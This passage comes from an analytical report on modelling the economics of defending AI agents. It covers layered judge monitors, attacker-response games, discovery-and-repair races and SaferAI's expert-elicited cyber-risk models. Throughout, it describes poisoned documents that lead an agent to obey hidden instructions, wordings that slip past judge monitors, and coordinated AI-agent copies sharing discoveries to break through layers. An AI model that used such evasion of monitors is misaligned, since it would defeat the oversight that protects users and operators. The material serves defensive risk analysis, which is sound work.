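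This figure is far too low, because the number of failures varies and lucky attackers need far fewer than 285. At each layer the attacker is in a race between breaking through and getting caught. Both have a 5 percent chance per attempt, so the attacker wins about half of these races. The chance of winning 15 in a row is about one in 33,000, which means that about three of the 100,000 attackers get in. The exact calculation averages over all possible numbers of failures and gives

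[1 + d(1 − p)/p]^(−n)

as each attacker's chance of getting through. In the example this is about one in 22,400, so the company should expect 4.5 successful attackers and has a 99 percent chance of at least one. If successful attempts can expose the attacker too, the chance of a breach is still 87 percent. Getting below 5 percent with the exact formula takes 22 layers instead of 15.

The correction also changes which improvements are best. Lohn sums up his model in the rule that nd/p − ln(N_A) should be comfortably above 1, where N_A is the number of attackers. The rule makes it equally good to double the layers, the detection rate or the attempts needed per layer. With the exact formula, these choices have very different effects:

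| Stack facing 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 20 attempts each, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 layers | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| 40 attempts per layer | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| 10% detection | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |

Lohn's main claim holds for the number of layers. Each extra layer lets the company face about twice as many attackers at the same risk, so the number of layers needed still grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. Layers that are harder to breach and better detection also help a great deal, but their benefit no longer grows exponentially.

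The model also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because Lohn reasons that they would fear defenders listening in. This is plausible for rival criminals but less so for thousands of copies of one AI agent under a single operator. If such copies share every discovery, and the company removes each copy it catches without repairing what that copy had broken, the group fails only about 285 times in total and loses about 14 copies before it gets in. Full repair after every detection would erase the group's shared progress, so fast and complete repairs may be worth more than several extra layers.

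Lohn's 2019 paper has a version of the delay model in which repairs lag behind. The number of layers must exceed the number of attackers times the time needed to find and fix a broken layer, divided by the time needed to break one. If breaking a layer takes a day and finding and fixing it takes five days, the defender needs more than five layers against one attacker and more than 500 against 100. Lohn calls this "whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organisations that face many attackers.

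### Adding layers, hardening them or watching more closely

A target such as a 0.1 percent chance of any breach makes sense when the first breach does all the damage, as with the theft of a trade secret. When losses are small and repeated, such a target can lead to overspending. Suppose each judge costs $250,000 a year, as in the running example, and its misses are independent of the others'. The second judge prevents 18.8 successful attacks a year, so it pays for itself if each would have cost more than about $13,000. The third prevents about two a year, so each would have to cost at least $127,000 to justify adding it. The sixth, which brings the chance of a breach under 0.1 percent, is worth buying only if a successful attack would cost about $109 million or more.

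For a company with a fixed target, Lohn's 2019 paper compares many weak layers with a few strong ones. One curve shows every combination of layer count n and miss rate p that meets the target, and another shows every combination that a given budget can buy. The cheapest stack that meets the target is where the two curves just touch. Lohn assumes for the budget curve that a layer costs A/(p − p_best), where A sets the general price level and p_best is the miss rate of the best layer that money can buy.

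If p_best is zero, halving a layer's miss rate doubles its price. To reach a joint miss rate of q, the company needs ln(1/q)/ln(1/p) layers, and the total cost is

A × ln(1/q) / (p × ln(1/p)).

The cost is lowest at a miss rate of p = 1/e, or 37 percent, where p × ln(1/p) is highest. This miss rate equals Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending as a share of expected loss, because both come from maximising x × e^(−x). If a judge that misses 10.5 percent costs $250,000, the company could meet its 0.1 percent target against 200 attempts with twelve layers that each miss 36 percent, for about $870,000. Meeting it with six layers that each miss 13 percent would cost about $1.2 million.

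This favours many cheap layers, but the cost calculation leaves out dependence between layers and interrupted work, which both favour fewer, better layers. With a dependence factor of 2, the miss rate per layer that minimises total cost falls from 37 to 18 percent, and the total cost rises to about $1.6 million. If each layer wrongly flags 4.2 percent of legitimate actions, as the better of Yang's two judges did, twelve independent layers would block 40 percent of legitimate actions and six would block 23 percent. Weak layers can be less disruptive, though. Twelve layers with the 0.4 percent false alarm rate of Anthropic's judge would block just under 5 percent.

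Sending flagged actions to a person instead of blocking them shifts the burden to the reviewer. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) combines the same product of miss rates with a limit on how many alerts a human analyst can handle. Once alerts exceed that limit, making a layer more sensitive mostly lengthens the queue.

When attackers learn, a company can compare all three kinds of improvement by the loss each would prevent. The table starts from 15 layers facing 100,000 attackers a year, and uses the exact formula and the running example's loss of $20,000 per success.

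| Improvement | Successful attackers a year | Yearly loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | – |
| Add a sixteenth layer | 2.3 | $43,000 |
| Raise detection from 5% to 6% at every layer | 1.1 | $67,000 |
| Harden every layer from 20 to 25 attempts | 0.7 | $75,000 |

The company should buy the improvement with the largest net benefit, meaning the loss it avoids minus its full cost, including interrupted work. It should then recalculate, because each purchase changes the value of the others. Better detection is attractive here if one monitoring system covers all 15 layers, since hardening may mean paying for 15 separate upgrades.

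Detection isn't always worth funding, however. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between detection and prevention, and proves that the defender should spend everything on prevention once attacker capability passes a threshold. The threshold is lower when detection does more to increase the risk of extreme losses. Lohn's models leave out this effect of detection, and in his formulas more detection always makes the defender safer.

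## The case for modelling an attacker who responds

Lohn's formulas assume the same number of attackers however many layers of defence there are. The running example also assumes 200 attempts a year whether the company has one judge or two. Real attackers choose their targets and how much effort to put in, often after seeing the defences. A second judge might lead some of them to give up and others to attack a tool that the judge doesn't cover. Several groups of researchers therefore argue that the model should calculate the number of attacks from what attackers gain and what they spend.

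### Cox's criticism of the product formula

In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked terrorism risks with the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence. The running example's expected loss of $420,000 has the same form, with the 200 attempts as the threat, the miss rate as the vulnerability and the cost per success as the consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox argued that this formula is a poor guide to spending.

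One of Cox's objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose the judge misses 16 percent of attacks in half the weeks of the year and 5 percent in the other half, and attackers send three times as many attacks in the bad weeks. The averages can still be 200 attempts and a 10.5 percent miss rate, but the company loses $530,000 instead of $420,000. Cox also pointed out that risks calculated this way don't add up across targets, that the scores don't show how best to divide a budget, and that the inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He recommended a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against that response. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds after seeing the defence.

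Ezell and colleagues defended the standard method by arguing that the probability of an attack depends on current knowledge, just as the probability of an earthquake does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the list may avoid the top two as well defended and the bottom two as too difficult, which would make the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, may choose the attack the experts ranked first and so confirm their prediction. The same could happen with AI systems, since an attacker can use the miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish to decide which kind of attack to try.

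Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn something the defender doesn't know. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has 60 percent. A successful attack kills a million people, but the defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, perhaps after research that reveals whether an attack would work. The table gives the expected deaths.

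| Defence | Attacker does no research | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who considers only the original probabilities will protect B heavily, which is the best choice only if the attacker does no research. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In this example, that defence is light protection on both.

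Past attack data can mislead for the same reason. In another of their examples, type B attacks are easier than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, and ordinary attackers succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. Yet 46 percent of all past type A attacks succeeded and only 11 percent of type B, because the elite attackers had mostly used A. A defender who relied on these overall rates would strengthen A, and if everyone then moved to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A company that ranks its agent's weaknesses from incident logs could make this mistake.

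### Adversarial risk analysis

To solve a Stackelberg game in the standard way, the defender has to know the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide such things. They add that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes a ruthless and perfectly calculating opponent. Adversarial risk analysis keeps the idea of a responding attacker but treats the attacker's gains and beliefs as uncertain. For each possible defence, the defender

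1. draws a set of gains and beliefs for the attacker from a probability distribution,
2. works out which attack would be best for an attacker with those gains and beliefs,
3. repeats this many times and counts how often each attack comes out best.

These counts give a probability for each attack that depends on the defence. The defender then chooses the defence with the best expected result.

The method can reverse a decision in the running example. Suppose each of 200 attackers makes one attempt a year if it is profitable. With one judge, an attempt is profitable if a success is worth more than 9.5 times the cost of trying. With a second judge that misses half of what the first one misses, the ratio has to be above 19. The company doesn't know any attacker's ratio, but believes that every value between 10 and 30 is equally likely. All 200 then attack a system with one judge, but only about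 110 attack a system with two. The second judge therefore reduces the expected loss from $420,000 to $115,000, whereas the company would calculate a reduction to only $210,000 if it assumed a fixed number of attempts. At a price of $250,000, the second judge brings a net gain of $55,000 instead of a net loss of $40,000. If the ratios lie between 20 and 40, however, all 200 attackers continue and the second judge brings a net loss of $40,000.

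The calculation is harder when the attacker can't see the defence, because the defender must also estimate what the attacker expects. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) uses the example of undercover marshals on aircraft. The defender in this example believes there is an 80 percent chance that the hijackers can analyse the defender's decision, and models that analysis too. The defender stops adding levels of "what they think we think" when there is no more information to put in. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to companies that also face accidental failures and can buy insurance.

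Adversarial risk analysis still depends on judgments about the attacker, and Brown and Cox distrust such judgments. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that expert forecasts of what political actors will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. Estimating an attacker's costs may be easier than estimating the chance of an attack directly. A more certain advantage of adversarial risk analysis is that the predicted number of attacks changes when the defences change, which the product formula doesn't allow.

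### A race to find the flaw

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies a Stackelberg game to AI systems. In the model, the company and the attacker race to find a single flaw, such as a wording that always gets a malicious instruction past the judge.

1. The company commits to a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ. It takes an average time of 1/m to find and fix the flaw before anyone exploits it, and 1/μ to repair the system after an attack.
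2. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an amount of search effort a, which costs c per unit. Each unit of effort finds the flaw at rate r, a measure of the attacker's skill.
3. The attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m). This is the compromise probability.
4. An attacker who wins the race gains v per unit of time until the repair. The expected profit is therefore (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

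The attacker keeps adding effort until another unit would cost more than it brings in. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero gives

(ra + m)² = θm/μ, where θ = vr/c.

Substituting this into the compromise probability gives

p = 1 − √(mμ/θ).

Once mμ reaches θ, the attacker's best choice is not to search at all. For the first small amount of searching, each unit of effort has about an r/m chance of winning the race, and a win is worth v/μ, so the expected gain per unit is vr/(mμ). If that is no more than the cost c, searching is never worthwhile. Deterrence is harder when the attacker gains more or is more skilled, and easier when searching costs more.

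Suppose θ is 4 and the company takes an average of one month to find a flaw and one month to repair a successful attack, so both rates are 1 per month. The compromise probability is then 1 − √(1/4), or 50 percent.

| Discovery rate | Repair rate | Compromise probability | Average months compromised per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
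| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Raising either the discovery rate or the repair rate to 4 deters the attacker, and so does raising both to 2. If a unit of each rate costs the same, doubling both is cheaper, since it takes two extra units instead of three. Raising discovery alone is the cheapest way to deter the attacker only if a unit of repair costs at least four times as much as a unit of discovery. When the company can't afford deterrence, doubling the repair rate helps more than doubling the discovery rate. Either change lowers the compromise probability to 29 percent, but faster repair also halves the length of each compromise.

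The deterrence rule depends on Majumdar and Chavan's stated assumption that the attacker pays for the whole search in advance. An attacker who rents computing power by the hour could stop searching and paying as soon as the company fixes the flaw. Each hour of search then costs c and has a chance r of finding something worth v/μ. Searching is profitable whenever vr/μ is greater than c, no matter how quickly the company discovers flaws. With the same numbers, only a repair rate of 4 would deter this attacker; raising both rates to 2 would not. The company would still prevent some compromises by discovering flaws first, but this would no longer deter the attacker from searching.

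### When deterrence is worth buying

Deterring an attacker may be possible but not worthwhile. Let L be the company's loss per month of compromise, κ the price of one more unit of discovery, and m₀ the company's starting discovery rate. If the repair rate is fixed and the attacker is still active, the company's best choice depends on κ. The last column uses L = 8, in arbitrary units of money, with θ = 4 and both starting rates at 1.

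| Price of discovery | Best choice | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| κ at least L/(2√(θμm₀)) | Buy nothing | At 2 or more, compromise probability stays at 50% |
| κ between the two limits | Buy some protection | At 1.5, discovery rises to 1.78 and compromise probability falls to 33% |
| κ at most L/(2θ) | Deter the attacker | At 1 or less, discovery rises to 4 and attacks stop |

When θ doubles, the highest price at which deterrence is worthwhile halves. A company facing more capable attackers may therefore rationally stop trying to deter them.

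If the company can also buy faster repair, at a price η per unit, it should buy nothing only when κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6. Deterrence is best when κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. Between these ranges, the company buys more discovery, more repair or both, and accepts some attacks. At κ = 1.5 and η = 2, for example, it raises discovery to 1.09 and repair to 1.63, and the attacker still wins a third of the races. As long as the company is buying both, a lower price for repair leads it to buy more repair and less discovery. Compromises become shorter but their probability stays the same, so a count of successful attacks would not show the improvement.

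Majumdar and Chavan also varied the attacker's costs, with κ at 0.6 and η at 1.2. At a search cost of 0.6 per unit, deterrence is worthwhile and costs the company 2.58 if it can buy both kinds of protection, compared with 3.40 if it can buy only discovery. When the search cost falls to 0.25, deterrence is too expensive. The attacker then wins 58 percent of races under either policy, but the average time compromised is 0.25 months with both kinds of protection and 0.58 months with discovery alone. At a search cost of 0.125, the company should put all its extra money into repair, and its total cost, including losses, is 4.10 instead of 6.57. If AI makes searching for flaws cheaper, this pattern favours spending on detection and repair after an attack over spending on deterrence.

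The paper describes its parameters as illustrative. Its simulations agree closely with its formulas, with 49.8 percent of flaws compromised where the formula gives 50 percent. But the simulations draw random times from the model's own assumptions, so they check only the algebra.

### Whether the repairs ever finish

The race is about one flaw, while an AI system has many. Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a company that keeps testing and repairing will eventually fix all of them. Their coverage theorem considers a fixed list of N possible attacks and requires three things:

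- Persistent discovery. In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a chance e of being found.
- Effective repair. The company fixes every attack it finds before the next round.
- No lost repairs. Later updates never undo an earlier fix.

An attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)ᵗ. Adding this up over all N attacks, the chance that any of them still works after t rounds is at most

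N(1 − e)ᵗ.

This falls towards zero, so the company eventually fixes everything. The rounds don't have to be independent. With 10,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, the company can be 99 percent sure of having finished after about 1,375 rounds. A hundred times as many attacks would add only about 460 rounds, but cutting the chance of discovery to 0.1 percent would multiply the number of rounds by about ten.

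However, a long list usually makes each attack harder to find. If each round tests one of the 10,000 attacks at random, repairing them all takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 520. Repairs that generalise therefore help far more than repairs that block a single prompt.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. As the paper notes, more varied testing doesn't prove that every attack has a chance of being found. Further training can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, and the company can never finish if fixes are undone, even rarely. If each fixed attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of working again, about 100 of the 10,000 attacks will be open at any time. To guard against this, Majumdar and Chavan suggest checking every update against a growing collection of past attacks. The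 checks should also include harmless requests, so that an update can't pass by blocking everything.

The theorem gives no finite completion time when the attack surface keeps growing. Longer conversations and new tools keep making new attacks possible. Each attack still gets fixed eventually if it has some lasting chance of discovery, but by then there are others. Suppose new features add ten attacks per round and testing finds each open attack with a 1 percent chance per round. The number of open attacks then settles at about 1,000. A company can truthfully say that it eventually fixes every flaw and still have about 1,000 open flaws on any given day, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

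### When partial protection is worse than none

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, some protection is often the best choice. Austin Ebel and Debasis Mitra reach a different result in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. Their attacker makes repeated, independent attempts that each succeed with probability s, and stops when another attempt would cost more than it is worth. If a breach is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, the attacker gives up once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly c/G. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering s to that level the "price of deterrence".

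In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and is worth $100,000 to the attacker, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. With no spending on security, an attempt has a 79 percent chance of success, and spending lowers that chance along Gordon and Loeb's exponential curve. Deterring the attacker means lowering it to 9.5 percent, which costs about $90,000. This is worthwhile because a defender who spends nothing can expect to lose about $94,000. Under Gordon and Loeb's model, the defender would spend only about $26,000.

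Spending part of the $90,000 doesn't work. As attempts become less likely to succeed, the attacker makes more of them, up to a point. If the defender spends $51,000, the success rate per attempt falls to 24 percent, but the attacker roughly doubles the number of attempts and still gets in 63 percent of the time. The defender's total cost is then $114,000, more than if it had spent nothing. A small change in the starting success rate can also reverse the best policy. If that rate is 81 percent instead of 79, deterrence costs more than the entire potential loss, so the defender should spend nothing.

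Optimal spending can approach the full loss, far above Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent ceiling, because the last dollars needed for deterrence are unusually valuable: they end the attacks altogether. Ebel and Mitra find other cases in which moderate spending is best, so a company's choice isn't always all or nothing.

### Dividing protection among targets

A responding attacker also changes where the money should go. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) concluded that a defender facing random threats should concentrate spending on the sites where it reduces damage the most, while a defender facing a strategic attacker should spread spending to protect whichever site is most vulnerable.

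Suppose each attempted attack through the agent's email tool costs the company $2,500 on average, and each attempt through its command tool costs $2,000. The company can buy ten units of protection. Each unit reduces the average cost of an email attempt by $100 or of a command attempt by $150.

| Division of the ten units | Attempts split evenly at random | Attacker picks the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
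| All on commands | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Eight on email, two on commands | $1,700 | $1,700 |

The second division makes the two tools equally attractive to the attacker, who then gains nothing by switching. This division is the better choice if strategic attackers make more than 20 percent of the attempts.

*Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) finds something similar for layers, using data on US school shootings. The defender should invest more in outer layers against random threats, but divide the money so that the attacker is indifferent between layers when threats are strategic. The second result applies when an attacker can choose which layer to attack, such as in a school with people at the gate and in the classrooms. It doesn't directly apply to two judges in a row, because an attack on the agent has to get past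 both.

Most defenders face a mixture of strategic and non-strategic attackers. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models this mixture for governments facing terrorists, and *Optimizing defensive resource allocation in layered systems* (2026) models it for layered defences. The 2026 paper finds that a model with only strategic attackers isn't always the best guide, especially when the attacker is probably not strategic. AI agents probably face both kinds, since some attackers plant the same text in thousands of documents and others study one company's defences.

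### What the defender has to know

Each of these results depends on facts about the attacker that the defender may not know. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, θ contains everything about the attacker. If the company raises both rates to 2 because it believes that θ is 4, but it is actually 5, the attacker wins 11 percent of the races. An attacker with a θ of 16 wins half of them. A company facing many attackers therefore has to deter the one with the highest θ or accept that some will keep attacking. It can measure its own discovery and repair rates, and paid testers can help it roughly estimate what a search costs. The attacker's gain is harder to estimate, particularly if the attacker wants secrets or disruption instead of money.

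Ebel and Mitra's result is more fragile. Suppose the defender with the 79 percent starting rate spends $90,000 on deterrence, but a breach is actually worth $200,000 to the attacker. The attacker still attacks and succeeds half the time, so the defender's total expected cost is about $140,000. If the defender had known the true value, it would have spent nothing and expected to lose $97,000. Ebel and Mitra point out that each side could try to mislead the other about these values, and they leave irrational attackers to future work.

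The coverage theorem requires no knowledge of the attacker's motives, but it assumes the company's tests can find every attack the attacker could use. Robust optimisation needs only a list of what the attacker might know, with no probabilities attached. But its answer depends on that list, and a very long one can lead to the expensive, pessimistic protection that Banks and colleagues criticise.

In a Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the defences before deciding what to do, so fast repair deters only attackers who know about it. Brown and Cox suggest that revealing credible information about countermeasures can reduce the threat. This is a reason for an AI company to publish how quickly it finds and repairs flaws. Publishing miss rates for each kind of attack is riskier, because it also shows attackers which kinds the defences miss most often.

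## The case for scenario models built from expert estimates

A defender rarely knows what a breach is worth to an attacker, or how many attackers are capable of one. Supporters of scenario models think the defender should estimate these numbers anyway, because any decision about defences already assumes something about how an attack leads to harm. They argue that the defender should write down every step from attack to harm, put a range on each number and calculate the result, even if there is little data.

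Users of FAIR build scenario models from expert estimates for ordinary cyber risk, and SaferAI, a research organisation, does so for attacks that use AI. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, to AI systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wisakanto's method estimates likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if someone does. The assessor places the result in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability.

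### One attack path as a Bayesian network

The running example's 200 attempts a year could come from 1,000 poisoned documents, if the agent obeys one in five. The chance that a document leads to a successful attack is then

P(agent obeys) × P(judge misses, given that the agent obeys) = 0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021.

This gives the same 21 successes and $420,000 a year as before (the figures are invented). But both steps probably depend on how well the attacker wrote the document. A Bayesian network can include this dependence. It is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, and each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities pointing to it. Here, arrows run from the document's quality to both steps.

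| | Crude documents | Well-crafted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents | 80% | 20% |
| Agent obeys | 10% | 60% |
| Judge then misses the action | 3% | 15.5% |
| Successful attacks a year | 2.4 | 18.6 |

If the company tested its judge on harmful actions with the same 80–20 mix, it would measure a miss rate of 5.5 percent. Multiplying that by 20 percent gives 11 successes a year, about half the true number. The estimate is too low because the agent mostly obeys the well-crafted documents, and those are also the ones that fool the judge.

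The network also makes the estimate easy to update. If well-crafted documents rise to 40 percent of the total, successes rise to 39 a year. A company can also use the network to reason from a breach back to its likely cause. Since 89 percent of successful attacks come from well-crafted documents, a company investigating a breach should look for one of those first.

Larger networks need many more numbers. A step that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that even a simple model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be correlated. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent an attacker and a defender who keep responding to each other.

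### Putting a range on every number

FAIR users give each input a probability distribution and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a new value for every input and multiplies the values to get an expected loss. This differs from a simulation that keeps the inputs fixed and draws good and bad years from them.

| Input | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
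| Poisoned documents a year | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 |
| Agent obeys | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Judge misses | 10.5% | 5.25% to 21% |
| Cost per success | $20,000 | $5,000 to $80,000 |

Suppose the inputs are independent and each has a lognormal distribution, so that a value below half the middle estimate is as likely as one above double it. The 90 percent range for the expected yearly loss is then $67,000 to $2.6 million. The median is still $420,000, but the mean is $782,000 because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones.

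A company that ignores its uncertainty can reject a second judge that is worth buying. If the judge catches half of what the first one misses, the savings calculated from the company's middle estimates alone are $210,000 a year, which is less than the judge's $250,000 price. Averaged over the whole distribution, the savings are $391,000 a year.

The mean loss depends heavily on the top of each range, where there is usually the least evidence. If the cost per success had a range of $10,000 to $40,000, the mean loss would fall to $599,000. The mean also depends on how the inputs are correlated. With the original ranges, it would be $934,000 if the agent's obedience and the judge's misses rose and fell together.

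### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most detailed application to AI so far comes from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. They worked in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
2. Build a model of each scenario.
3. Estimate the damage when attackers get no significant help from AI.
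4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability.
5. Estimate how each input changes as AI gets better on those indicators.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, as in the two-step path above.

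The indicators were two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 competition-style puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts typically estimated the chance that a certain attacker completes a certain step with help from an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

To answer such questions, SaferAI used expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The exercise covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because each could require 50 estimates per expert in each round. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's 2026 follow-up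 post, the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

Some experts judged their own uncertainty better than others. Experts who judge it well should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was as high as 0.8 for some experts and as low as 0.08 for others. One expert appeared to overlook the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower.

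### Where human and model estimates differed

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five invented experts. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower.

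These gaps grow when the factors multiply. If two quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is 91 percent too low. In the full ransomware model, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large with human estimates as with the language model's. The language model's answers also varied less, and it sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, total risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and phishing by amateurs increased the most. Risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall arose because the model often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowers the mean even if the middle estimate stays the same.

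The seven increases also depend mostly on a language model's judgment. They assume that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, and both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism. They think comparisons between risks are more useful. The follow-up post repeats the warning and adds that SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents.

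Later work gives some support for using language models as estimators. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of these models to predict how well AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI report.) The two leading models were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. But the models' stated ranges were too narrow to rely on, containing the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time across models and benchmarks.

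Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study and found the source of one disagreement. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the average payment, but the written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Without those reasons, this would have looked like a disagreement about ransomware. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median.

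Experts have even less evidence to work from outside cybersecurity. SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have nothing like the decades of breach reports available for cyber, so they have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

### Measuring a control by the catastrophes it prevents

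SaferAI's models hold defences constant, so they can't directly give the value of a new one. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, start from the defence instead. They define control effectiveness as

K = (chance of catastrophe without the control) / (chance of catastrophe with it).

A value of 1 means the control does nothing, and 2 means it halves the chance of catastrophe. In the running example, the first judge lets through 10.5 percent of harmful actions, so its K is 1/0.105, or about 9.5. A second, independent judge would raise the combined K to about 91. But if it misses half of what the first judge misses, the combined K is only 19. Karim and colleagues warn against multiplying the effects of overlapping controls.

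They calculate both probabilities with a Markov model, in which a system moves between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic at given rates. The catastrophic state is absorbing, meaning the system can't leave it. The chance of catastrophe is the chance of reaching that state within a set time.

One of their examples is a warehouse robot that has 0.75 seconds to avoid a collision after an attack corrupts its sensor data. The chance of catastrophe with controls is 50.6 percent and K is 1.527, so the chance without controls must be 1.527 × 0.506, or about 77 percent.

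A simplified version shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a compromised robot heads for a collision at a rate α of 2 per second, while the controls contain the problem at a rate β of 1.7 per second. Within t seconds, the chance of a collision is

α/(α + β) × (1 − e^(−(α + β)t)).

For 0.75 seconds, this gives 51 percent with controls and 78 percent without, close to the published figures. Doubling the containment rate lowers the result with controls to 36 percent and raises K to 2.1.

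K is misleading without the probabilities behind it, because it can make controls look better even when the robot is more dangerous. If the simplified robot had unlimited time instead of 0.75 seconds, its chance of a collision with controls in place would rise from 51 to 54 percent. K would also rise, from about 1.5 to 1.85, because a robot without controls would be certain to crash.

Karim and colleagues then calculate a risk score:

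risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K.

For the robot, the numerator is about 3.91 million. Dividing it by 1.527 gives a score of about 2.56 million, so the controls remove about 35 percent of the risk. The score isn't in dollars, and Karim and colleagues say it is only for comparisons. They assigned the input values by judgment and have not calibrated them on real systems.

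The comparisons can still help a builder decide which control to examine first. When Karim and colleagues weakened one control at a time, weaker response and weaker detection raised the robot's score the most. For an agent handling bank loans, weaker detection raised the score the most.

The company needs both the probabilities and the dollar cost of a collision to decide whether a control is worth its price. If the robot faced ten such attacks a year and each collision cost $50,000, the controls would save about $133,000 a year.

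### From a model to a purchase

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. In the Monte Carlo example, the cost per success accounts for 57 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the loss, and the other three inputs account for 14 percent each. SaferAI made a similar calculation for its nine scenarios and found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty.

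SaferAI also looked for bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers fail most often. In the ransomware scenario without AI, gaining higher privileges on a machine was harder than moving to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving to other machines was harder. SaferAI suggests that defenders could use such findings to decide where to invest.

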